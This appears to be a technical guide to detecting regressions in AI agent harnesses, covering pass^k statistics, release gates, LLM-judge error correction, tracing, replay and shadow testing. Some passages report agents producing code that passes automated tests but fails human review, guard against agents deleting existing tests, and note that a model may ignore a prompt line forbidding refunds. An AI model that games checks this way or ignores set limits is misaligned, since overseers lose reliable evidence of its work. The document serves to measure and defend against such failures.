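A team should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Two tasks with success rates of 100% and 80% average 90%, but their pass^5 values are 100% and 33%, which average 66%. When there are few trials per task, raising the observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. For nine successes in ten trials, this method gives a pass^5 of 59%. An unbiased estimate is the proportion of five-trial subsets that contain no failure, which is 126 out of 252, or 50%.

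Differences look larger in pass^k. A drop from 98% to 95% per trial lowers pass^5 from 90% to 77%. Pass^k gives a better idea of what users will notice, but it doesn't make the drop easier to detect, because it is calculated from the same runs.

A regression suite on which the agent scores 100% can reveal losses on the tasks it contains, but it gives little information about harder work. The shop's agent could fall from 60% to 40% on complicated exchanges while still answering every simple question correctly. Anthropic describes how the code-review company Qodo at first saw little benefit from Claude Opus 4.5 because its short coding tests did not show the model's gains on longer tasks. Those tests would also have missed a loss on longer tasks.

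Benchmarks that rank models can discard easy tasks. Terminal-Bench removed two from version 4.0 because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. A regression suite should usually keep such tasks, since they can reveal when a change breaks something that already works. Five successes in five attempts also don't show that an agent will always solve a task, because an agent with an 87% success rate will get five out of five about half the time.

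### Blocking a release on the results

Anthropic's course advises running 20 to 50 real tasks on a schedule and after any change to the agent's configuration. In Claude Code, that configuration includes the instruction file, skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and hooks (scripts that run at set points). If the pass rate drops, someone reviews the change before it goes in. The sample script runs each task once and blocks the change if any task fails, although the course allows a lower pass threshold for a suite of this size.

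A gate that requires every task to pass would cause many false alarms. If a suite has 30 tasks and each succeeds 98% of the time, all 30 pass with probability 0.98³⁰, or 55%. The gate would then block 45% of harmless edits, and engineers would learn to rerun it until it passed.

For this reason, Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking changes based on single runs. They prefer to run evaluations in batches and track the combined pass rate over time. That avoids most false alarms, but a combined rate can hide two broken tasks, as it did in the refund example, and a trend may become clear only after the change has reached users.

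A compromise is to run each task three times and block the change if any task fails at least twice. With the same 30 tasks, this rule would block a harmless edit about 3% of the time. If a task's success rate had fallen to 50%, the rule would miss the drop half the time, so the number of trials has to depend on the size of the drop the gate needs to catch.

The tests Mullen and Gunderman describe are also smaller than the refund task. Each checks a single action, such as asking a question when a request is unclear or running the validator after editing a build file. A failure shows which behaviour changed, whereas a lower score on a long task may take hours to explain. A suite of these tests can't show that the whole job succeeded, and Mullen and Gunderman recommend keeping end-to-end evaluations as well.

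They also suggest letting a language model rewrite the system prompt until a failing test passes, using the rest of the suite to catch side effects. This is convenient, but it tunes the agent to the suite. If someone tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt has an 80% chance of passing each task, the best prompt will score about 90% by luck. A team that works this way should base its release decisions on a second set of tasks that it never uses for tuning.

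### CursorBench and stale tasks

*How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes CursorBench, Cursor's in-house task suite. Its tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. A tool traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it, pairing a real request with a solution that a developer kept. The requests are short and often vague, so many different solutions may be correct, and agents grade the results. Many tasks come from private code, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data.

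This method leaves out requests on which the agent failed so badly that nobody committed the result. That matters little for a regression suite, which checks that what already works still does, but the suite is a poor guide to the agent's worst failures. Cursor's engineers may also ask for different things than its customers do.

According to Jain, CursorBench's model rankings agree more closely with Cursor's measurements of live use than those of public benchmarks do. Jain supports this with a chart but doesn't quantify the agreement in the text. The comparison is also between models, which usually differ more than two versions of a harness, so it doesn't establish that a harness version scoring two points lower on CursorBench would do worse with users. Jain acknowledges that measurements on live traffic reveal regressions that CursorBench misses, such as output that satisfies a grader but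 feels worse to a developer.

Cursor refreshes the suite every few months because developers' requests change. By the third version, the typical task involved about twice as much code as in the first. In May 2026 Cursor added harder problems, and scores from before and after that update are not comparable.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show which old results are still usable. The first number changes when tasks, prompts or resources change, and everyone must then rerun their agents. The second changes when only the graders change, so old runs just need to be graded again. A change in the third number leaves old results valid. Version 4.0 raised the first number, and its maintainers also repaired 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or checks were unreliable or unclear.

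A private suite needs the same kind of upkeep. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, a task whose check requires a refund after 20 days will fail an agent that correctly follows the new policy. The team has to update the policy and the check, then run both configurations again. It is also sensible for someone other than the candidate's author to approve the removal of a task that the candidate fails.

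### Work that passes the check but not a reviewer

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a study comparing automated checks with human judgement. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the code had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

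The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the problem at all. METR also checked 27 issues for the opposite error and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change.

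METR doesn't treat this as a limit on what the agents can do, because each had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

A lenient check is harmless in a release gate as long as the share of unacceptable work among the passes stays the same, because the incumbent and the candidate benefit equally. It becomes a risk when an edit changes that share. METR found that the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, which the tests don't measure. A prompt line that urges the agent to finish quickly could lower code quality without affecting the test results.

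Extra checks can reduce the risk. A sample task in Anthropic's course runs the tests and a style checker, and verifies that the agent has not removed any line from the existing tests. People should still read some passing runs, especially after an edit that affects how the agent writes.

### Testing the suite itself

A suite may pass because the agent is sound or because no task exposes the agent's faults. To find out which, one can delete a line of the system prompt and rerun the suite. If the results get worse, the suite covers the behaviour that the line controls. If they stay the same, either the line does nothing or the suite lacks a task that tests it. This kind of removal revealed the problem with the word-limit line of April 2026, once the evaluations were broad enough.

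In an invented example from Anthropic's course, an insurer's instruction file tells the agent not to log the contents of requests and responses. Someone shortens the file by deleting this line, which looks redundant because other safeguards keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs a whole response, including an unmarked free-text field with a customer's name and phone number. Four of the task's five checks still pass, including the insurer's own privacy script, and only the check written for the deleted rule fails.

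Removing each line in turn takes 12,000 runs with 60 lines, 40 tasks and five trials per task, so most teams would remove lines in groups or test only those they plan to change. The results are also misleading when two lines have the same effect, because deleting either one alone changes nothing.

Mutation testing applies the same idea to the rest of the harness. Engineers plant faults one at a time and count how many the suite detects. Bhardwaj proposes four classes of faults for agents, in the prompt, the tools, the model and the context. In the shop's agent, the team might swap the descriptions of two tools or drop tool results after three steps. If the suite detects 14 of 20 planted faults, its mutation score is 70%, and the team can add tasks to catch the other six, except any that make no difference to users. As with any regression, one failed trial is not enough to count a fault as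 detected.

The score depends on which faults someone thought to plant. A team would have scored well and still missed the Claude Code bug that removed old reasoning if nobody had planted a fault that appears only after an hour of inactivity.

Coverage is easier to measure, because a team can calculate it from traces it already has. Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that the suite's runs call at least once. Path coverage is the share of known routes through a task that the runs follow. For example, a refund with an identity check and a refund without one are two routes. Bhardwaj adds measures for states, boundary cases and models. If the agent has 12 tools and the suite's runs call nine, a regression in the other three will probably go unnoticed. High coverage is weaker evidence that the suite would catch a regression, because a run can call the refund tool while the check examines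 only the closing message. Planting a fault in the refund tool would reveal that gap.

### Choosing tasks by what changed

Running the full suite after each edit can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 tasks 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, at $5 to $15 per run. His own experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each. Teams whose agents work for hours on one task have the most reason to run only part of the suite.

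CASPER, a method Muse and colleagues published in August 2026, tries to find the tasks affected by a change from a small sample. It runs the whole suite on the incumbent and extracts ten measurements from each trace, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edits the same file. A search algorithm uses these to form groups of 5 to 19 tasks in which the agent behaved similarly and mostly passed or mostly failed. After a change, CASPER runs one to four tasks from each group on the candidate. It then ranks the groups by how likely they are to have got worse, so the team can run the top-ranked groups in full. The method does not read the edit itself, although its name stands for "change-aware" prioritisation.

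CASPER was tested on two prompt changes and two model changes, all with mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Each ranking was scored by how early the regressed groups appeared in it. CASPER scored 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order. That is an improvement of 8% to 49% overall, and 27% to 49% for the prompt changes.

These results are less impressive than they sound. The percentage gains depend on a puzzlingly low baseline, since a random order should average about 0.5 on this measure. Sampling one to four tasks per group already means running between a tenth and almost half of the 500 tasks. Muse and colleagues compared CASPER only with a random order, which ignores the sample results. A simpler method, such as ranking the groups by the number of new failures in the sample, might do as well.

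Many teams can choose which tasks to run first based on what they changed. After a change to the refund tool, the shop's team could run the refund tasks first and get results within minutes. It should still run the whole suite before release, since a change to one tool can affect other requests too.

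## Traces and the tools that grade them

A task suite shows which tasks failed, but not why. It also can't grade live requests, because they arrive without a prepared success check. A team has to use traces to explain failures and to grade live requests.

### One run, step by step

The table shows an invented trace of the shop's agent handling the half-returned order. Step 1 is the whole run, and the other steps are nested inside it.

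| Step | Operation | Input | Output | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole run | Customer asks for the money for order 1182 | Reply: £40 refunded, toaster not yet received | 17,020 / 320 |
| 1.1 | Model call | System prompt, tool definitions, request | Call to look up the order | 3,100 / 60 |
| 1.2 | Order lookup | Order 1182 | Kettle received, toaster not received | |
| 1.3 | Model call | All of the above | Call to refund the kettle | 3,290 / 70 |
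| 1.4 | Refund | Kettle, £40 | Error: timeout after 10 seconds | |
| 1.5 | Model call | All of the above | Call to list refunds on the order | 3,420 / 55 |
| 1.6 | Refund list | Order 1182 | None | |
| 1.7 | Model call | All of the above | Call to refund the kettle | 3,540 / 70 |
| 1.8 | Refund | Kettle, £40 | Refund accepted | |
| 1.9 | Model call | All of the above | The reply | 3,670 / 65 |

The record for step 1 would also hold the configuration hash and the model's name, and every step has a start and end time.

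The success check from the golden task would pass this run. Only the trace shows that the refund tool timed out and that the agent checked for an existing refund before retrying. A candidate that skipped steps 1.5 and 1.6 would reach the same final state in most runs but would occasionally refund a customer twice.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software keeps of its own activity. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with a start, an end, a parent span and a set of named attributes. Each row of the table would be one span.

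OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to agent operations, such as `invoke_agent` for the whole run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. On an `invoke_agent` span, only the operation and the provider are always mandatory. The error type is mandatory if the operation failed, and the agent's version is mandatory if it is available. Token counts and the sampling temperature are recommended.

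Some of these fields help with versioning. The agent's version is free text, so a team can store the configuration hash there. The conventions also have separate fields for the model the harness requested (`gpt-4` in the documentation's example) and the model that answered (`gpt-4-0613`). If a provider points an alias at a newer model, the second field can show the change.

Traces include the system prompt and messages only if developers opt in. Greptime (2026), a database company, explains that one line of code produces spans for programs that use OpenAI's Python library, but developers have to turn on the capture of prompts and answers separately. This default protects customers' personal data, but it can leave a team with complete counts of errors and tokens and no text for a judge to read.

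The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry labels nearly all the attributes "Development", with exceptions such as the error type. It asks tracing libraries written for version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep their old names unless a user opts in to the new ones. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, according to a notice on the old page (OpenTelemetry's *Moved*). TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes that repository as still in development.

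Upgrading the tracing library can rename a field. If an alert counts tool errors under the old name, its count drops to zero and the candidate appears to make no tool errors. For this reason, the library's version belongs in the configuration record.

### From live traces to golden tasks

Trace-evaluation tools support much the same routine. A team collects traces, selects some, grades them, groups the results by configuration and compares the groups. It then turns the important failures into golden tasks.

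At the collecting stage, for example, the monitoring service Honeycomb requires a conversation ID on every agent span and uses it to group all the traces from one conversation. Without the ID, a session that a user resumes after a break could look like two unrelated short ones, and a fault like Claude Code's lost reasoning would be harder to recognise.

AgentAssay, the open-source tool that accompanies Bhardwaj's paper, covers the later stages. It stores each trace with its input, agent version and time, so a team can retrieve all the traces of one version or draw a random sample. It compares the candidate with a saved baseline and recommends deploying it, blocking it or reviewing it manually. Bhardwaj calls for manual review when the results are inconclusive or the tests covered too little of the agent.

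Teams need to choose carefully which traces to grade, because graders cost money and people prefer to read suspicious traces. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests in a week, and 500 of the runs contain a tool error. If 30% of those runs and 3% of the others fail, the overall failure rate is 4.35%. A team that grades 100 runs from each group will find 33 failures in 200, or 16.5%. That sample is good for finding faults, but to estimate the failure rate the team has to weight each group by its share of the traffic. It must also sample both configurations the same way.

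To turn a failed trace into a golden task, someone has to rebuild the starting state, write a success check and remove the customer's personal details. The starting state is missing because the trace contains only the request and the tool outputs, not the database behind them. Replaying a recorded run is a separate technique with its own limits.

### Rules, outcome checks and judges

A fixed rule checks the steps of a trace. The shop could require that an order lookup precede every refund, or that no run contain more than three tool errors. Rules take little enough compute to apply to every trace, and they produce the same result each time. They can also flag harmless behaviour, such as skipping the lookup when the agent already has the order's details from earlier in the conversation, and they may miss a bad run that breaks none of them.

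An outcome check, such as the golden task's query of the payments table, gives the strongest evidence, but live requests rarely come with a known correct result. The shop can still check general conditions, for instance that no refund exceeds the value of the goods received.

LLM judges handle the rest, such as the wording of replies. Bhardwaj recommends using rules or executable checks wherever possible, and averaging several verdicts where a judge is unavoidable. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error, such as always accepting the agent's claim that it issued a refund.

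### Correcting an observed rate for judge errors

Two numbers describe a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of failed runs that it flags as failures. Its false-alarm rate, a, is the share of successful runs that it flags. If the true failure rate is f, the judge will flag a share r of all runs:

r = f·s + (1 − f)·a

Solving for f gives the corrected rate:

f = (r − a) / (s − a)

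*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in epidemiology in 1978. Papers on judges usually write it for success rates, so their "sensitivity" refers to successful runs. Bhardwaj instead multiplies the probability that the agent is right by the probability that the judge is right. That product underestimates the share of runs the judge passes because it leaves out failed runs that the judge passes by mistake. If an agent succeeds half the time and the judge errs in 10% of cases either way, the judge will pass 50% of runs, while the product is 45%.

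To estimate s and a, people grade a set of runs and the team compares their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 100 failed runs and 5 of 100 successful ones. If it flags 8.75% of the incumbent's runs and 11% of the candidate's, then

- incumbent: (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 5%
- candidate: (0.11 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 8%

The raw scores rose by 2.25 points, while the estimated rise is 3 points. If a judge's two error rates are the same for both configurations, it multiplies every difference between them by s − a, known as Youden's J.

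The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Five false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 2% to 11%, and if it were 8.75%, the incumbent's corrected failure rate would be zero. A confidence interval therefore has to account for the uncertainty in s and a. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this, although it graded comments on scientific papers. Its judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers calculated the intervals by redrawing both error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times.

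They also had to assume that the judge's error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs. This assumption is the weak point when comparing two configurations. Suppose a new prompt line makes the agent sound more certain, and the judge catches only half of its failures as a result. The candidate's failure rate could then rise from 5% to 8.3% while the judge still flagged 8.75% of runs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison less accurate. It compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points that excluded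 the true difference. The judge's error rates differed between the models, with a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval to −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

The shared correction turned a near-tie into a deficit of 8.9 points even in mathematics, where the measured values of J were moderate and the difference between the models could have been due to chance. These were exam answers from two different models, and two versions of one harness will usually be more alike. But a harness edit can still change the features that sway a judge, such as length or tone.

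Fiedler's preferred method, PPI++, starts from the human verdicts on some of the candidate's own runs and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all runs − judge's average on the labelled runs)

If people find that 92% of 200 labelled runs succeeded, and the judge passes 90% of the same runs but 88% of the full 5,000, then with λ = 0.6 the estimate is 92 + 0.6 × (88 − 90) = 90.8%. The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. When the judge is poor, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the success rate from the human labels alone. In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the method found the right direction of the difference but misestimated its size, putting it at about 15 points. It also requires new human labels for every candidate, which many teams will find hard to supply for each prompt edit.

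### Measured accuracy on agent traces

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested judges on the traces of web-browsing agents. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 35% to 39% of the runs it passed had failed, depending on what the judge could see. It rejected 14% to 26% of the successful runs. About 93% of its warnings about side effects were false. Adding screenshots to the input reduced the share of real side effects it caught from over 70% to 32%. GPT-4o mini was a small model even then, and current judges should do better.

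*iPrefBench* (2026), which tests whether phone agents respect a user's preferences, reports one of the best recent results. On 100 sampled runs, its judge agreed with human graders on 97.0% of tasks. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.94. The judge worked from a list of specific criteria, which is easier than deciding freely whether a run was good. With only 100 runs, the true agreement could be between about 91% and 99%. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that roughly half the runs succeeded. If the judge had the same 3% error rate on an agent that fails in only 5% of runs, more than a third of the runs it marked as failures would be successes.

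Human graders disagree too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs. Before discussing their differences, pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. A team that checks its LLM judge against a single person can't tell whether a disagreement is the judge's error or the person's.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a stronger design. Three experts each labelled the same 100 runs, from five agent configurations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, including database changes. This is a fair test of the judging itself, but it can't reveal errors caused by missing information, since the experts would make them too.

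Long runs are even harder to grade. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks the judge to identify, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. The answer depends on earlier steps, sometimes hundreds of them, so *OSWorld-Pro* gives the judge the whole trace in a single request.

These studies used different tasks, judges and measures, so their results can't be read as a trend. To measure its judge's error rates, a team has to label its own runs.

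### Why a new judge breaks the comparison

The flagged share depends on the judge as well as the agent. Suppose the shop replaces its judge with one that catches 95% of failures instead of 80% and raises false alarms on 2% of successful runs instead of 5%. With a true failure rate of 5%, the flagged share falls from 8.75% to 6.65% although the agent hasn't changed. If a harness edit in the same week raised the failure rate to 7%, the new judge would flag 8.5% of runs, and the dashboard would show a slight improvement.

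*iOSWorld* (2026) rescored 128 human-graded phone-agent runs with five other judges. One of them, GPT-5.4, rejected far too many runs. Larger judges did not agree better with the human graders, and neither did judges from the same company as the agent's model. A team that switched its judge to GPT-5.4 as an upgrade would have seen an apparent collapse in quality.

The human labels remain valid after the team switches judges, because they describe the runs. Fiedler cites guidance from LangChain, which makes the LangSmith trace service, and from Microsoft to run the new judge on the same labelled set. The team should also regrade the incumbent's stored traces, so that the same judge grades both sides of the comparison. A judge's model identifier can be an alias too, so the team should also record the versions of the judge's model, prompt and criteria.

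### Behavioural fingerprints

A pass or fail verdict discards most of a trace. Bhardwaj proposes keeping more of it in a behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers calculated from each trace. They describe

- how often the agent used each tool and each type of action
- the length, nesting and branching of the run
- the length and complexity of the final output
- errors, and the share from which the agent recovered
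- total cost and cost per step.

Many of these numbers rise and fall together, so the method first reduces them to the few combinations that account for 95% of the variation. It then applies Hotelling's T² test, which compares two averages made up of several measurements:

T² = [n_b·n_c / (n_b + n_c)] · (f̄_b − f̄_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f̄_b − f̄_c)

Here n_b and n_c are the numbers of incumbent and candidate traces, and f̄_b and f̄_c are their average fingerprints. The matrix S records how much each measurement normally varies and how the measurements vary together. A large T² means the averages differ by more than normal variation would explain. For a single measurement, T² is the square of the t-statistic. If the incumbent averages four tool calls per run and the candidate five, with 20 traces each and a standard deviation of one, T² is 10. A difference that large would arise by chance about three times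 in a thousand.

Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes with about 20 runs, whereas pass/fail testing detected none with 100. This comparison is misleading because the pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and scenario, so there was no fall in success for a pass/fail test to detect.

The 86% is hard to interpret too. Bhardwaj doesn't state how the baseline and the candidate differed, or how often the test raises an alarm when they are identical, which matters because a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. He says experiments with deliberately planted regressions are still in preparation. Elsewhere the same results section gives the detection rate as 79% or 80%. He also reports there that the full system detects 94% of changes without running the agent, although he points out that a new version has no stored traces to analyse. The paper is a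 technical report by one independent researcher.

Fingerprints may still be useful, because they should detect a jump in token use that leaves the success rate unchanged, as in version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code. But a changed fingerprint doesn't always mean a loss of quality, since an edit meant to shorten replies should also change it. A fingerprint can also miss a loss of quality, because the listed measurements don't include success or the arguments of tool calls. An agent that refunds the toaster instead of the kettle, in the same number of steps, leaves the same fingerprint. A team could first compare two batches of runs from its incumbent to find the false-alarm rate, and then read traces after any alarm before deciding on a release.

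### What a trace leaves out

A trace covers only the system that recorded it. In the refund run above, suppose the bank had received the first request despite the timeout and completed it an hour later. The customer would now have £80, but only the bank's records would show the second payment. Every step in the trace would still look correct, and a judge would probably rate the agent's caution highly.

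Other harm takes time to appear. If the agent gives the customer the wrong deadline for returning the toaster, nobody will notice until the shop rejects the parcel two weeks later. If the shop stores the run's identifier with the order, it can find the trace and its configuration when the customer complains.

Traces omit some steps. The software that contacts the payment service may retry a failed request automatically, so the trace shows one call when the service received three. A trace of Codex after the hardening change could have shown that a calculation was slow, but not that a missing environment variable caused the slowdown.

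Whole runs can be missing as well, because an agent that crashes may lose its unsent trace. A simple check is to compare the number of traces with the number of requests the web server received. If there are 10,000 requests and 9,940 traces, and 497 of the recorded runs failed, the failure rate appears to be 5%. If the 60 missing runs all crashed, the actual rate is nearly 5.6%.

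## Replaying recorded runs and shadowing live traffic

Golden tasks cover only situations that someone has written down. Replay tests the candidate on real customer requests from stored runs, while shadowing uses copies of live requests. In both cases, the tool results and customer messages were responses to the incumbent, so they may stop making sense once the candidate does something different.

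### A question the incumbent never asked

In a recorded conversation, a customer tells the shop's agent that she has sent back order 1182 and wants a refund. The incumbent version looks up the order, refunds £40 for the kettle, explains that the returned toaster hasn't arrived, and asks whether she needs anything else. She answers, "No, that's everything, thanks."

The candidate has a new prompt line that tells it to ask about missing items before it refunds part of an order. In the replay it makes the same lookup as the original run, so the recorded result still applies. Then it asks, "Is the toaster on its way as well?", and the recording has no reply to that question. If the replay software serves the customer's next recorded message anyway, the candidate reads "No, that's everything, thanks", concludes that she is keeping the toaster and closes the return. The grader marks this as a failure,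 although the real customer had mailed the toaster back the day before and would have said so.

A replay can also hide a failure. Some real customers would give up at the extra question and never get their refund, but a recorded customer always answers. The team can instead end the replay at the question and have someone judge whether it was worth asking. This lets the team compare that one decision, but not whether the refund gets completed. Shadow traffic has the same problem, because the live customer sees and answers only the current harness's reply.

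*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly runs diverge after a change of model. The experiment, which used mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified tasks, rebuilt each run's state at a chosen step and continued from there with either the same model or a different one. After a switch 30% of the way through, about three quarters of the runs took a different action at the next step. On average, the first difference came after 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps.

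Some of that was ordinary variation. When the same model continued its own run, the figure was 74% for one model and 27% for the other, even though both ran at temperature zero. The models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, and a harness edit may well change less than a new model does. The control is still worth copying. If a team replays the current harness against its own recorded runs and 30% diverge at the first step, a 35% divergence rate for the edited harness is weak evidence that the edit changed anything.

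### How Chronicle replays an incident

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that turns a recorded failure into a test. A developer marks the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route. Each time a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle stores the input, the output and details such as the model version. It numbers the crossings of each named boundary, so the second model call becomes `agent[2]`.

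The developer then chooses which crossings will run new code. Chronicle executes those live and returns recorded outputs for the others, a technique that Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay. Successive calls to a recorded boundary get its stored outputs in order. If the agent calls that boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, the replay stops with an error. At the end, an assertion checks what the agent did, for instance whether the refund tool refused a payment.

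In one of the benchmark's incidents, the agent used the order number as the refund amount. In the shop, that would mean refunding £1,182 for order 1182. The repaired tool refuses amounts above a fixed cap. The test replays the first model call from the record, so the tool always receives the same wrong amount, and then runs the current version of the tool. If the test also replayed the tool's recorded output, it would return the bad refund whether or not anyone had added the cap.

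Because this test takes the model's first decision from the record, it can't detect a prompt edit that changes that decision. Testing such an edit requires running the model live, and later records may then not fit. The count check will catch some mismatches. In the trace from the previous section, the incumbent listed existing refunds before it retried a payment that had timed out. A candidate that skipped the list would call that tool too few times, and the replay would stop. But if the candidate tried to refund £65 instead of £40, it would make the same number of calls and receive the recorded "accepted". Only an assertion about the amount would catch the error. The count check also misses changes in the order of calls and doesn't cover unmarked boundaries.

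### What six incidents can establish

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six recorded failures, each consisting of a model call, a tool call and another model call. They replayed each run 20 times entirely from the record and got identical results every time. In all six cases, the cut-point tests failed the faulty tool and passed both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. Running the whole suite once took 3.6 milliseconds and made no paid model calls, so a team could run such tests on every code change.

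This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but we can infer little from it about how many real regressions it would find. The benchmark used deterministic stand-ins for models, so the 20 repetitions check Chronicle's bookkeeping, and running 200 would have added little. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together, and they make no claim about failures outside the set. Even if the six incidents had been a random sample of real ones, detecting all six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%.

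Their mutation study is more informative. They planted 192 small faults in the repaired tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51. Another 110 were undetectable because they did not change the result for the recorded input. For example, a cap raised from £500 to £600 still blocks a refund of £1,182. The other 31 changed details that the assertions were designed to ignore. A baseline that served every step from the record detected none of the faults.

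The benchmark contains no loops, retries or parallel tool calls. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an exception at a recorded boundary, so if the shop's payment timeout had raised an exception, the replay could not have reproduced it.

### Rebuilding the state behind the record

Stored answers don't cover new calls made by the candidate, so some methods restore the system that produced the answers. Gonuguntla re-executed the recorded commands in a fresh container up to the chosen step, after which the agent could take any action. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as before. This works for benchmark tasks because each one comes with its starting environment.

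A trace from a real user doesn't include a full copy of the user's files. *Trace2Eval* (2026) has an agent reconstruct the files from the trace, then repeats the original tool calls and compares the results with the recorded ones. If they all match, the copy is good enough for the current harness's calls. If a candidate harness opens a file that the current one never opened, it will use a part of the copy that this comparison didn't check.

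When the recording has no customer reply to something the agent says, a simulated customer has to supply one. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes saving snapshots of the agent, its environment and the conversation, then resuming from them with different simulated user responses. In the refund example, a simulated customer could answer the question about the toaster, but someone has to decide whether she has posted the toaster, because that information isn't in the original conversation.

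Recorded runs may contain errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents on simulated airline customer service and found that 68% included actions taken by the grader rather than the agent. Replaying the stored actions reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the more complex cases, and removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%. A team should therefore check that its replays reproduce the incumbent's results before using them to judge a candidate.

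Some replay tools deliberately prevent the model from diverging from the recorded run. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to test how a model server handles agents' traffic. When a recorded step contains a single function call, the tool forces the model to call that function again. At the 95th percentile, replays used at most 1.18 times the recorded number of input tokens, while fresh live runs used up to 4.98 times as many. Forcing calls makes the load repeatable, but it hides cases where the candidate would have chosen the wrong function. Gretz and colleagues use live runs to measure quality.

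### Shadowing a live request

Suppose the shop wants to shadow the candidate on a tenth of its traffic. For each selected request, the procedure is as follows.

1. Copy the request. The incumbent answers the customer as usual, and a queue passes the same message and conversation history to the candidate, so the customer never waits for it.
2. Isolate the credentials. The candidate has its own keys, which can read orders but can't issue refunds or send emails. A prompt line forbidding refunds is not enough, because the model may ignore it.
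3. Block or simulate writes. When the candidate calls the refund tool, a wrapper stores the arguments and returns an error or an invented result.
4. Run the candidate and store its trace with the configuration hash and a label that keeps it out of the live statistics.
5. Compare the decisions: which tool each configuration called, with which arguments, and what it would have told the customer.

Shadowing can cause false disagreements when the candidate runs after the incumbent has changed the data. If the candidate looks up order 1182 a second after the incumbent has refunded the kettle, it will find the refund and correctly decline to pay again, but the dashboard will show a disagreement. To avoid this, the wrapper can give the candidate the incumbent's lookup result or a copy of the data from before the request.

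A disagreement doesn't show which configuration was right. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent differ on 300 of 5,000 requests (6%), and reviewers look at 100 of these without knowing which configuration did what. They prefer the candidate in 30 cases and the incumbent in 45, and find no difference in the other 25. The estimated change in quality is 6% × (30 − 45)/100, or −0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. The reviewers have learned a lot about how the candidate differs, but they can't be sure it is worse.

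With longer conversations, the team can give the candidate the incumbent's history at every turn, which keeps the customer's messages sensible but tests only one turn at a time. The alternative is to let the candidate continue from its own earlier replies, but then the customer's messages gradually stop fitting the conversation.

### Tools without consequences

Whatever the team puts behind the candidate's tools determines how far a run can go.

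| Option | What happens when the candidate tries to refund the kettle | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The order lookup is real, but the payment service refuses the refund | Everything the agent would do after a successful write |
| Stub | The tool always returns the same answer, such as "accepted" | Timeouts, refusals and decisions that depend on the real answer |
| Simulated environment | A program or language model invents a plausible answer | Any behaviour of the real service that the simulation gets wrong |
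| Copy of state | The refund changes a copied database | The bank and other outside services, and anything that has changed since the copy |

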